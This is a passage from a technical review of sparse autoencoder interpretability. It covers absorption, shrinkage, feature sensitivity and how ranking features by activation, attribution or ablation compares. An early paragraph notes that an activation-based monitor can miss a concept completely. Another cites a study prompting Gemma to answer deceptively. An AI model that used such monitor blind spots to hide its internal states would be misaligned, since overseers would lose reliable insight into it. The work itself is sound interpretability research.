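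Concepts 1 and 8 formed an antipodal pair, and the same SAE feature was the closest match for both. It fired on every sample of concept 1, and ablating it there had a specificity of 535. On samples of concept 8 its score was negative, so the encoder returned zero and ablation had no effect. But when Bal forced the feature to a negative value, concept 8's output rose with a specificity of 310. All five antipodal pairs found across the two SAEs behaved this way, with steering specificities between 143 and 310 for the concept on which the feature didn't fire. A monitor that used this feature's activation to detect concept 8 would miss it every time, even though steering along the feature's direction is a very effective way to produce it.

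The matching rule may exaggerate the problem. It keeps only the single closest feature and ignores the sign, so the count would miss a second feature that pointed towards concept 8 with a cosine of 0.999. A dictionary with 128 features for 22 concepts has room for such a feature, and Sun and colleagues found that SAEs trained on GPT-2 and Gemma often do learn a separate feature for each side of an axis. If that happened here, concept 8 would be visible in the activations under another index.

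Features can also go silent because their pre-activations are not among the k largest that TopK keeps. One feature in the degraded SAE, with a cosine of 0.924, was so close to the cut-off that rounding differences between operating systems determined whether it was active. On Windows the count was 4 of 19 instead of 3 of 18.

Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts ranging from geography to beekeeping and glassblowing. A real model has no true direction to compare with, so Bal wrote eight sentences with each concept and eight without, and took the difference between their average hidden states. Because this is only a rough estimate, Bal set the threshold for recovery at a cosine of 0.5.

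| Dictionary | Cosine required | Concepts recovered | Matched feature never fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy network, good SAE | 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 2 |
| Toy network, degraded SAE | 0.90 | 18 of 22 | 3 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.50 | 7 of 83 | 1 |

For one case in seven, a standard 95% interval puts the true rate between under 1% and nearly 60%. The median ablation specificity was only 1.6, and a single feature was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. The dictionary or the estimated directions could be at fault, and Bal doesn't settle which. The study is small and has a single author, and the re-run used one training run per SAE. It shows convincingly that a feature can match a concept's direction and never fire for that concept, but its percentages can't be taken as rates for language models.

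### Shrinkage

Even when the right feature fires, its activation can be too small. Suppose a hidden state contains an amount a of a feature's direction, which has length one, and no other feature overlaps with it. With an L1 penalty of strength λ, the best activation f minimises

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad f = \max\!\left(0,\; a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\right)$$

With λ = 1, a true amount of 3 becomes 2.5, and a true amount of 0.4 becomes zero. An encoder can't solve this problem separately for every input, but training pushes it toward similar underestimates, a bias called shrinkage. In the simple case, shrinkage removes the weakest activations and distorts the ratios between the rest, but keeps their order. It also makes attributions too small, and the missing amount ends up in the error term.

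Bal measured shrinkage with a test that Gao and colleagues devised. The test keeps an SAE's choice of active features and its decoder fixed, and adjusts only the activations to rebuild the hidden states as well as possible. Bal applied it to 5,000 held-out hidden states, using an L1 and a TopK dictionary that both had about four active features. The L1 activations rose by 22.5% on average, and the squared error fell by 91%. The TopK activations changed by only −0.05% on average, but their error still fell by 65%, so some individual activations were evidently too high and others too low. The 22.5% figure comes from one penalty strength on one toy network, and a weaker penalty would shrink activations less.

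### Feature absorption

Feature absorption is a more familiar failure than antipodal pairs. It doesn't require two concepts that share an axis, only a general concept and a specific one that implies it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses the term when a feature appears to represent a general concept but does not activate on certain examples, where a more specific feature supplies the general concept's direction instead.

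One experiment produced feature absorption with four planted concepts at right angles in a 50-dimensional space. When the concepts occurred independently, an SAE with four features recovered all of them perfectly. With everything else unchanged, concept 1 was then made to occur only together with concept 0. The feature for concept 0 still had the right decoder direction, but it now fired only when concept 0 was present without concept 1. The feature for concept 1 learned a decoder direction that combined the two concepts.

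The sparsity objective favors combining concepts that occur together into a single feature. Suppose two concepts have separate features with perpendicular directions of length one. An input that contains both then needs two activations of 1, which add up to 2. A single feature pointing along the sum of the two directions can reconstruct the same hidden state with an activation of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers both the L1 penalty and the number of active features without reducing reconstruction accuracy.

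Chanin and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a few examples in a prompt and had it name the first letter of a word. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the letter from the model's hidden state. One feature in an early layer looked like a detector for words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that were on S words with the share of S words that activated it, was 0.81 out of 1. It fired on most S words but not on "short", although the probe classified "short" correctly and the model could spell it.

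The feature that fired on "short" was one for that word in all its forms. Its decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe's S direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But its activation was about five times as large, so it added a similar amount of the S direction to the residual stream. Ablating it damaged the model's answer far more than ablating any other feature did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from its decoder direction and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. In this case the large activation belonged to the feature that mattered, but a label based on its top texts would be "short", which doesn't indicate why the feature mattered for spelling.

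Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every one of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. They count a word only if all the main features for its letter are inactive, the probe identifies the letter correctly, and one other feature that points slightly along the probe's direction has a much larger ablation effect than the rest. This count is conservative because it excludes cases where several features share the absorbed direction or the main feature fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17, because attention has by then copied the letter to the final position and ablating anything at the word itself has little effect.

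The weakly firing case matters when interpreting the size of an activation. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) describe a soft form of absorption in SAEs for image models, in which the general feature weakens, but does not switch off, as the specific one strengthens. A feature for tennis might then be less active on a picture full of tennis rackets than on one that only hints at the sport. The researchers found that both soft and full absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies that current SAE designs produce.

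The specific concept can also be the one to vanish. *HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for a dictionary that represents apples, bananas and pears by one shared fruit direction. Suppose k of the specific concepts are present and each differs from the shared direction by an amount α. Separate features cost k times the sparsity penalty λ. One shared feature costs λ once, plus a reconstruction error of α²k. The shared feature is therefore cheaper whenever

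$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

For three concepts with α = 0.5, the switch occurs at λ = 0.375, so whether the dictionary contains an apple feature can depend on a training setting.

### Do features fire on similar texts?

First letters are convenient because anyone can check them, but most features have no such definition. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without one. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and defined the feature's sensitivity as the share of new passages that activated it. A bad label could not cause a low score because the method didn't use written labels.

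They applied the test to a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automated test of interpretability, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 (under 2%) fired on a fifth or fewer. These features look clean to anyone who reads the texts that activate them most, because those texts leave out the cases where the feature fails to fire.

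The language model may have written poor imitations. To check this, human annotators rated 62 generated passages that had failed to activate their feature, without knowing which passages were which. They judged 79% of these passages indistinguishable from the feature's real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate the feature.

Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from an average of 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million. The true figures may be lower, because Tian and colleagues left out rare features and those that stopped firing when they shortened the passages. These exclusions removed 79% of the features in the widest dictionaries. They also recorded only whether a feature fired, not how strongly.

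### A task with known variables

*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) used a task that researchers had already traced through GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work suggested that three variables matter: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and which of them comes first.

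With those variables they built a dictionary by hand. The vector for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over all prompts where that holds, minus the overall average. To change a variable, they subtracted the vector for its old value and added the vector for its new one. In over 80% of cases, the model then made the same prediction as when its whole activation was replaced with one from a prompt with the changed variable. This result sets a standard for SAEs to meet and shows that the model's activations separate cleanly into these variables.

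The SAEs performed worse than the handmade dictionary. Those trained on the task's own prompts could change the word-order variable and, to a small extent, the single name, but only by altering more features than the handmade dictionary needed. SAEs trained on general web text often needed changes to 32 or more features before the edit had a noticeable effect. Labels were still useful for the SAEs trained on the task, where keeping only the features that closely tracked some combination of the variables preserved much of the model's performance.

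Makelov and colleagues also found that a slightly larger signal can keep an SAE from learning features for another signal that is just as important to the model. They call this feature occlusion. In their example, one head's attention pattern depends on both names, and removing either one changes the logit difference by about 0.5. Yet across a wide range of training settings, the SAEs learned many clean features for the single name and few for the repeated name. The vectors for the single name were slightly longer, and when the researchers artificially shortened them, the number of features for the repeated name rose steadily. An occluded signal may have no feature whose activation researchers could inspect.

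The word-order variable had the opposite problem. It has only two values, but the SAEs split it into ten or more features, each active on an apparently arbitrary subset of prompts. Any one of these features would be zero on most of the prompts with the corresponding value.

These results come from one task in one small model, with SAEs that Makelov and colleagues did not tune exhaustively. The results also depend on their choice of variables, since a dictionary could represent the same computation with different ones. But the editing test allowed for this by letting each edit use whichever features worked best.

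As a control, they also trained SAEs whose decoder directions stayed at random values. SAEs trained on the task clearly beat these controls, but SAEs trained on web text only matched them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tried similar controls on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Dictionaries with partly random weights scored 0.73 on a benchmark of causal editing, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A successful intervention on a set of features is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary contains the model's own concepts.

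### What a zero activation can show

A zero activation establishes only that the feature adds nothing to the reconstructed hidden state at that position. How strongly it suggests that the concept is absent depends on how often the feature fails to fire when the concept is present. Suppose a concept is present in 10% of texts and its feature never fires without it. If the feature fires on 86% of the texts with the concept, about the average for the million-feature dictionaries, then a zero lowers the chance that the concept is present from 10% to about 1.5%. If it fires on only 20% of them, the chance is still about 8%.

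This calculation treats misses as random, but several of the failures above are systematic. The S feature's zero on "short" carries no information about the letter, because the dictionary is built so that the feature does not fire on that word. Testing more of the other S words would not reveal this gap. Weak concepts are also missed systematically. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) planted 16,384 concepts in artificial hidden states and varied how much their strengths fluctuated. With larger fluctuations, SAEs learned more accurate directions, but their features fired less accurately because weak instances were hard to tell apart from other concepts' interference.

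A better test of absence looks at the whole hidden state. If p is the concept's direction, estimated with a probe, the amount of it that the dictionary accounts for is

$$\sum_j f_j\,(d_j \cdot p)$$

plus a constant. On "short", this sum would include the S component carried by the word's own feature. The error term's product with p belongs in the total too. A probe has the reverse weakness, since it can pick up information that the model never uses. Chanin and colleagues needed both tools for this reason, the probe to find words where the letter was present and ablation to find the feature through which the model used it.

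### From toys to large models

Researchers who plant concepts in the data can check an SAE's features against known correct answers, which real models lack, but the scores depend heavily on how they set up the data. In *SynthSAEBench*, the best SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs, which train a series of nested dictionaries. They reached an F1 of about 0.88 at detecting their matched concepts, compared with 0.97 for probes trained with the correct answers. Korznikov and colleagues planted 3,200 concepts of varying frequency in 100 dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered 43% of them, while Matryoshka SAEs and two other types recovered only 7–9%. All four types explained about 71% of the variance and found almost exclusively the most common concepts. When every concept was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the other three almost none.

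Matryoshka SAEs also matched the concepts' directions best in *SynthSAEBench*, but that study did not include the plain TopK design that did best in Korznikov and colleagues' study. *SynthSAEBench* also uses different data. It puts its concepts in 768 dimensions and arranges many of them in hierarchies, while Korznikov and colleagues' concepts occur independently. No one knows which settings resemble a language model, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge. They add that real concepts may not all be single directions and that real networks may contain phenomena no one has thought to include in synthetic data.

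They argue that toy failures are still informative, because an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work when they hold only roughly. This is reasonable for a mechanism such as absorption, which first appeared in a toy model with four concepts and was later found in Gemma and confirmed by ablation. The argument is less convincing for estimates of how often failures occur. Toy successes are even weaker evidence, since a real model could violate any of the assumptions that made them possible.

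Planted data is also useful for testing benchmarks. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) examined two popular benchmarks that ablate features and measure the effect on classifiers. With 500 features ablated, SAEs on Gemma 2 2B scored lower on both benchmarks the longer they trained. On planted data, the benchmark that tries to remove a misleading cue ranked SAEs in roughly the reverse order of their true quality when it ablated many features. Nelson and colleagues used a benchmark of this type to compare signed and unsigned dictionaries, so their result calls for some caution.

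The effects of an intervention are also easier to trace in toy networks. In Bal's network, a single output step follows the hidden state, so an ablation affects the output almost immediately. In Gemma 2 2B, a change at layer 3 passes through more than twenty further layers of attention and MLPs, any of which can amplify it, cancel it or leave it unchanged.

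## Ranking the same features by activation, attribution and ablation

A researcher can sort the features active on a prompt by activation, attribution or ablation effect. If large activations reliably indicated large effects, all three lists would start with mostly the same features. In the best-known comparison, Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet on a few short prompts.

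### The capital of Kobe Bryant's state

One prompt was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". To complete it, Sonnet has to get from Bryant to the Los Angeles Lakers, then to California, then to Sacramento. The output measure compared "Sacramento" with "Albany", the wrong capital Sonnet was most likely to name.

The five features with the largest ablation effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles (mainly its area codes) and the Lakers. The same five ranked highest by attribution, in a different order. By activation, the Lakers feature ranked 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten highest by attribution.

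Three out of ten is still better than chance, since at least 162 features were active and ten picked at random would include at most 0.6 of the top ten on average. The three features with known low ranks all represent things the prompt never mentions and the model had to infer. An activation ranking may be especially likely to miss such intermediate steps, though three features are too few to establish a pattern.

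Across all the active features on this prompt and one other, attribution correlated with ablation effects at about 0.81 and activation at about 0.12. Attribution has a built-in advantage because it is a linear estimate of the ablation effect. The 0.81 therefore mostly shows that Sonnet's later layers respond almost linearly when one feature is removed. If the ablation effects kept their signs, activation also had a disadvantage, because it is never negative.

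The agreement is useful because attribution takes one backward pass, while ablating every active feature at every token of this prompt could take up to about 4,000 forward passes.

When Templeton and colleagues asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team ("Boston"), the Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The Los Angeles and California features had little effect, so ablation did not simply pick out every feature related to Bryant.

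They call the capital prompt "a somewhat cherry-picked example". On some other prompts, the features with the largest effects mostly represented the input words or the coming output, and revealed no interesting steps in between. They suspect that the relevant computation in those cases happened before or after the middle layer. The choice of example probably also exaggerates the gap between the rankings, since ranking by activation works less well when a prompt depends on facts it doesn't mention.

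### A prompt where the top feature agrees

In the second prompt, John wants to be alone and the model has to predict how he feels. The top two features by both attribution and ablation were one for needing or wanting to be alone and one for sadness.

Several of the features with the highest average activation fired on the marker that opens every text. Excluding these, the most active feature also ranked first by attribution. The next two were for the "be" in "want to be" and for the word "alone". These top three captured the idea that John states outright, but did not include the sadness feature, which represents an inference about him.

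### Removing features from a question answerer

Shu and colleagues compared rankings on a much larger set of prompts from SQuAD, a collection of short passages with questions about them. They used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B with an SAE at layer 9, and kept only questions the model answered correctly. For each question, they ranked the features in two ways, zeroed the top features in each ranking at every token, and had the model answer again. The table gives the percentage of answers that still matched exactly.

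| Features zeroed | Top features by mean activation | Top features by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8 | 80.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 51.2 |
| 20 | 85.5 | 39.5 |
| 30 | 75.4 | 37.8 |
| about 51 | 53.4 | 30.6 |

Zeroing the single top feature by activation times gradient did more damage than zeroing the top 20 by activation. Activation was still somewhat informative, since zeroing the bottom 51 or so features on either list left about 98% of answers intact, far more than zeroing the same number from the top.

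The pattern was similar on Llama 3 8B, but the gap was smaller. Zeroing ten features chosen by the activation ranking left 80.0% of answers intact, compared with 58.1% for ten chosen by the gradient ranking.

Only 18% of the top 51 or so features by activation were also in the gradient method's top 51. That overlap is likely better than chance if the lists ranked every feature active anywhere in the text, as they probably did. They must have drawn on a larger pool than the 103 or so features active per input, for which the overlap expected by chance would be 50%. If both lists had ranked the same 103 features, their bottom halves would have overlapped exactly as much as their top halves, but the bottom halves overlapped by only 0.33%.

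### Was mean activation a fair baseline?

The activation ranking used each feature's average over all input tokens, which favours features that are weakly active everywhere. In a text of 150 tokens, a feature with an activation of 30 on one crucial word and 0 elsewhere averages 0.2, while a feature with an activation of 1 on every token averages 1. The gradient method also averages over tokens, but the product of activation and gradient is close to zero wherever a feature hardly affects the answer, so a feature active only on the crucial word can still rank high.

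Averaging also makes the activation ranking depend very little on the question, because the passages have about 124 words and the questions about 10. When Shu and colleagues compared different questions about the same passage, 90% of the features in the top half by activation were the same, compared with 50% for the gradient method. The activation ranking is therefore unlikely to isolate the features behind a particular answer.

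The results from deeper layers may reflect the same problem. Zeroing the top 51 or so features ranked by activation left 53% of answers intact at layer 9, 74% at layer 20 and 70% at layer 31. Zeroing the same number ranked by gradient left 31%, 9% and 7%. Shu and colleagues conclude that input-based activations influence the output less in later layers. Another possible reason is that attention has by then moved much of the relevant information to the final tokens, so an average over the whole text mostly measures positions that no longer matter.

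The gradient method also benefited from using the model's own answer to compute the gradient and from leaving out suppressing features. The activation list could include suppressing features, and removing them would offset some of the damage from removing the others. A fairer comparison would rank features by activation on the question's tokens or at the final position. The experiment shows that average activation is a poor way to choose ten features, but part of the 40-point gap comes from the averaging.

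In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements to label true or false and instructed it to answer deceptively. They avoided the averaging by measuring features only at the final token, in layer 20. The correlation between a feature's average activation and the average size of its gradient term was 0.07, so even at the position where the answer forms, activation barely predicted how sensitive the output was to a feature.

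A feature's effect still depends on both factors, so adding activation can improve a ranking that leaves it out. Tiwari and colleagues also ranked features by how closely their decoder directions aligned with a linear probe for truth. Ablating the top 16 flipped 6.1% of the model's answers. When they chose 16 features using both alignment and activation, ablation flipped 17.6%. Ablating random features flipped about 1%.

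### Rankings by association with behaviour

Many studies rank features by how closely their activations track a behaviour across prompts, which should exclude features that are active on every prompt. Guo and colleagues compared several such statistics with attribution on factual recall, arithmetic and other tasks. They chose up to ten features per task on one set of prompts and ablated them on another. For every combination of model and task, the features chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or regression coefficients. The advantage remained after they divided each effect by the size of the change to the hidden state, so it was not simply due to larger edits.

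FDFI, a statistic that measures feature importance while allowing for dependence between features, did better than attribution on average in one of the four models, Gemma 2 2B.

A feature can also track a concept very closely but have only a modest effect. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) trained an SAE on GPT-2 small for the two-names task ("Mary" or "John") that Makelov and colleagues used. Features for particular names were 30 to 50 units more active when their name was the answer. Ablating one reduced the logit difference by about 0.7, from an average of 3.7. With fifteen such features ablated together, the model was still correct on 98% of prompts.

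Among these features, the more selective ones tended to have weaker effects, with a correlation of −0.56. The sample is small, so the negative relationship may not hold elsewhere, but the result does not support choosing the most selective features as the most important.

### When attribution does badly

Attribution did much worse on film reviews in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026), which applied three attribution methods to 116 SAE features from GPT-2 small. In the main comparison, the methods' rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the features' measured effects at no more than 0.28. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

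This result doesn't contradict the 0.81 from Claude 3 Sonnet, because the attributions explained a different output from the one the ablations were tested on. Xie and Al-Moubayed trained a separate classifier to predict sentiment from the features, and attributed its predictions to them. They measured ablation effects on GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. A feature can be useful to the classifier without GPT-2 relying on it for that choice. A gradient can predict an ablation effect only if it is computed from the output on which that effect is measured.

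The experiment also shows that much of an attribution's success at predicting ablation effects can come from identifying which features are active. For a linear classifier, attributions computed for one sentence correlated at 0.41 with the size of ablation effects on that sentence, while attributions averaged over many sentences correlated at −0.27. The averages included predicted effects for features that were inactive in the sentence, and ablating an inactive feature does nothing. Among active features alone, the sentence-level attributions lost their advantage, with a correlation of 0.20 compared with 0.29 for the averages.

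### Choosing features to change in an image generator

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) compared ways of choosing features in FLUX.1[schnell], a text-to-image model. The model often draws a red stop sign when prompted for a white one. They trained transcoders for the model and found a feature for red regions of the image. They aimed to suppress this feature and three companion features from the text side so that the model would draw the colour given in the prompt.

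They kept the number of features the same and changed only how they chose the three companions. Three methods used activations alone, choosing the features most active on the prompt, those with the greatest contrast to a neutral prompt, or those most often active together with the red feature across 48 prompts. The fourth used an attribution graph, which estimates how much each earlier feature contributes to the red one. Each method produced 240 images from eight prompts, and an annotator labelled them without knowing which method produced which.

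| Features suppressed | Requested colour (%) | Still red (%) | Object destroyed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 62.9 | 0.8 |
| Red feature alone | 56.2 | 43.8 | 0.0 |
| With the most active companions | 64.2 | 35.4 | 0.4 |
| With companions chosen by contrast | 23.3 | 0.8 | 75.8 |
| With companions chosen by co-activation | 76.7 | 1.7 | 21.7 |
| With companions chosen from the graph | 82.1 | 4.2 | 13.8 |

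The most active companions added only eight percentage points to what the red feature achieved alone. Companions chosen by co-activation across many prompts did far better, and the 5.4-point gap between them and the graph's companions was not statistically significant. Activations can therefore contain much information about which features work together, but the largest activations on a single prompt capture little of it.

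The graph's clearer advantage on this model was that its chosen features destroyed fewer objects. They did so in 33 images, including all 30 for one prompt, a blue strawberry. The comparison favours the graph because three of the eight prompts came from an earlier experiment in which the same features had already worked well. But the graph also beat co-activation on two other image generators, by 19 and 24 points among the images that had originally come out in the wrong colour. Only a vision-language model judged those images.

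Mazur and colleagues multiplied each chosen activation by −80. This intervention is far stronger than ablation and does not measure what each feature contributed to the original image.

The graph also included features that a ranking by activation on the relevant words would miss. For a baseball bat, the features most active on the words "baseball bat" represented the bat itself. The graph added features related to batters, hands and gloves, which were not active on those words. Across a set of prompts, suppressing the most active features replaced or removed the object in 46% of images. Suppressing the features added by the graph kept the object's shape but removed its identity in 88% of images, for example leaving a plain wooden stick, compared with 27% for the most active features.

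### Where an activation comes from

Activation can also mislead about what caused a feature to fire. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* tests this with SAEs trained on CLIP, a model that processes an image as a grid of patches. Attention mixes information between patches, so a feature can peak on one patch because of something in another. A "Despair" feature peaked on a piece of floor but fired only when the picture contained both spilled pills and a frowning face.

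To find the source of a feature's activation, the researchers treated the activation as the output and attributed it to the image's patches. They checked the results with an insertion test, which starts from a blank image and adds the patches back one at a time, in order of importance. Adding patches in order of attribution restored the feature's activation faster than adding them in order of activation. The best attribution method was one designed for transformers. The test is limited because a mostly blank image is unlike anything the model normally processes, but this limitation applies to both orderings.

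Most features activated most strongly at the location of their cause. The researchers checked the first 100 features at each layer by hand for ones that peaked elsewhere. They found few before layer 9 and about 14% at layer 22, the worst layer. The peak is therefore a reasonable first guess about the source, especially in early layers. Language models also mix information through attention, so their features may peak on a different word from the one that caused them, but the study did not test language models.

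### How few features carry the effect

A shortlist works only if a few features have most of the effect. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, measured this in a version of GPT-2 small with some additional training, on the two-names task and on completing a date range with a later year. The table gives the number of features needed to reach a given share of the total absolute attribution.

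| Task | Active features | 50% of attribution | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two names | 1,612 | 48 | 193 | 343 |
| Later year | 563 | 14 | 54 | 90 |

On both tasks, about 3% of the active features account for half of the total absolute attribution. On the names task, the top 48 features average about 1% of the total each, and the remaining 1,564 average about 0.03%. The top features may not account for half of the behaviour, because these are attributions rather than ablation effects, and because features that work against each other both add to a total of absolute values.

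Shu and colleagues found a similar concentration in their ablations. Zeroing the top ten features by activation times gradient broke 49% of the answers, and zeroing about 41 more broke only another 21%.

Activation is about as concentrated as attribution. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) reports that in the median SAE it examined, 3.3% of features account for half of the total activation and 26.6% account for 90%. These figures cover whole dictionaries rather than the features active on one task, so the comparison with attribution is rough. Still, sorting by activation will usually make a few features stand out, whether or not those features matter.

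### When activation is a usable shortlist

Activation is most useful for ruling out the great majority of features, which are inactive on a given prompt. A shortlist of the active features ranked by activation has to be long. On the Bryant prompt, it would need 162 features to include the five with the largest ablation effects, whereas a shortlist ranked by attribution needed only five.

A short list of the most active features can be enough when the question is what the model represents rather than what drives a particular output. Templeton and colleagues looked at the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". The five most active features were for the bridge itself, the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the names of particular bridges, and landmarks. The short list was enough here because they knew which word to look at and the text named the concept.

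On whole prompts, the most active features often concerned punctuation, syntax or particular words. Templeton and colleagues therefore looked for features that were active on every prompt in a related set and inactive on a set of contrasting prompts. This method still uses activations but relies less on their size. They used attribution to find the features behind a particular answer.

Once a researcher has chosen an output to explain, they have little reason to rely on activation alone, because a backward pass takes little compute. Neither ranking is good at finding what is missing from a text. When Xie and Al-Moubayed added a clause expressing sentiment to a neutral sentence, attribution scored 0.79 at identifying the features whose activations had changed, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion affects many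 features, each too slightly to detect.

A shortlist of features is also specific to one dictionary, even if the features are ranked by ablation. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that standard SAEs from separate training runs on GPT-2 shared only 5.5% of their top 50 features by ablation effect.

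## Steering experiments and readings from the weights

Unlike ablation, steering can test any feature in the dictionary on any prompt, even one where the feature is inactive. Researchers can also multiply a feature's weights by the model's weights to predict some of the feature's effects without running the model. Both approaches examine the feature's decoder direction, and the feature's activation gives little information about that direction.

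### Features that detect and features that push

A feature can be easy to explain by the text that activates it, by the text it produces, or by neither. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input features, which mainly capture patterns in the input, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the output. They score every feature on each role.

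Both scores use a list of 20 tokens derived from the decoder direction. Multiplying the direction by the unembedding matrix, which turns the model's last hidden state into logits, gives one number for each token in the vocabulary, and the list contains the 20 tokens with the highest numbers. Researchers call this method the logit lens.

For the input score, Arad and colleagues collect 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature and note the token where it peaks in each. If T is the set of those tokens and L is the list, the score is the share of T that also appears in L:

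$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|T \cap L|}{|T|}$$

The output score requires an intervention. They give the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. They then look up which token in L the model now ranks highest as the next word. If that token has rank r and probability p, in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

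$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right) p$$

and subtract the value of P without steering. The rank hardly matters in practice. With a vocabulary of 250,000, even a token ranked 1,000th has its probability multiplied by 0.996, so the score is close to the rise in probability of a single token.

One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. It fires on "primary", and variants of that word top its list. Arad and colleagues steered it on the prompt "She saw a". Medium-strength steering produced a sentence about a teacher, which they count as no effect. Strong steering made the model write "school" repeatedly, as if the preceding word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Variants of "hair" top its list, and steering it at a well-chosen strength led the model to describe a girl with messy hair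 in a crowd.

The "primary" feature did change the output when pushed hard, but apparently not towards the tokens on its list. A low output score therefore shows only that steering on one neutral prompt failed to promote the tokens that the decoder appears to favour, and the feature may still affect the output in other ways. The same happens to a lesser degree with the few features that score high on both measures. One has "contact" at the top of its list, and steering it made the model write about "lenses". Such features seem to act partly as if the word had just appeared in the text, so the model predicts what usually follows it.

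Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features from the layers in between scored low on both, perhaps because they take part in intermediate steps that a list of tokens can't describe.

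### How much does choosing output features help?

Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts successful steering by steering each feature on 50 short prompts and counting the tokens from its list in each continuation. The average was 0.5–0.6 tokens for all features and 1.1–1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Discarding the same number of features at random did not produce a similar increase. Selecting features only from later layers gave an average of about 0.8, so the score reflects more than depth. However, the test is partly circular because the score and the count use the same list.

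AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, avoids this problem. It pairs each concept with one SAE feature, and a language model separately grades from 0 to 2 whether the steered text contains the concept, is fluent, and fits the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is low whenever any one of them is low. The table gives results for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Wu and colleagues reported the results in the first five rows, and Arad and colleagues ran the experiments for the last three.

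| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 (a direction learned from labelled texts) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in mean hidden states | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, new run, unfiltered | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features, output score of at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
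| SAE features, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues claim in their abstract that filtering gives a two- to threefold improvement. That is true only if one compares the filtered features with the original run, where the gains are 2.9 times at layer 20 and 3.4 times at layer 31. Compared with the unfiltered features in the same run, the gains are 1.9 and 1.2 times. At layer 31, most of the apparent improvement came from repeating the experiment. Arad and colleagues suggest two reasons why the unfiltered features scored higher in the repeated run: they had to sample their own instructions, and grading by an outside language model can be unstable.

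The higher baseline also weakens the paper's claim that filtered SAE features beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, by 0.470 to 0.401. Unfiltered features reached 0.387 in the new run, and nobody knows what ReFT-r1 would have scored in that run. Filtering discards the concepts paired with weak features, so the last two rows average over fewer concepts than the others. The output score helps to choose features, especially at layer 20, but prompting still did about twice as well.

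Researchers can also use effects to describe features rather than to select them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues create output-centric labels from the tokens that a feature's decoder direction promotes. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues proposed intervention scoring, which rates a description by how well it accounts for the change in output when researchers intervene on the feature. According to Arad and colleagues, Paulo and colleagues found a weak negative correlation between how well activating texts explain a feature and its causal role. A feature with a clean activation-based label may therefore be a slightly worse choice for steering than one without.

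### Predicting a feature's role from its weights

Liu and Deng extend the logit lens to the encoder. They multiply a feature's encoder row by each token's embedding, the model's initial vector for that token. Tokens with high scores should activate the feature when they appear in the input. The decoder reading gives the tokens that the feature should promote.

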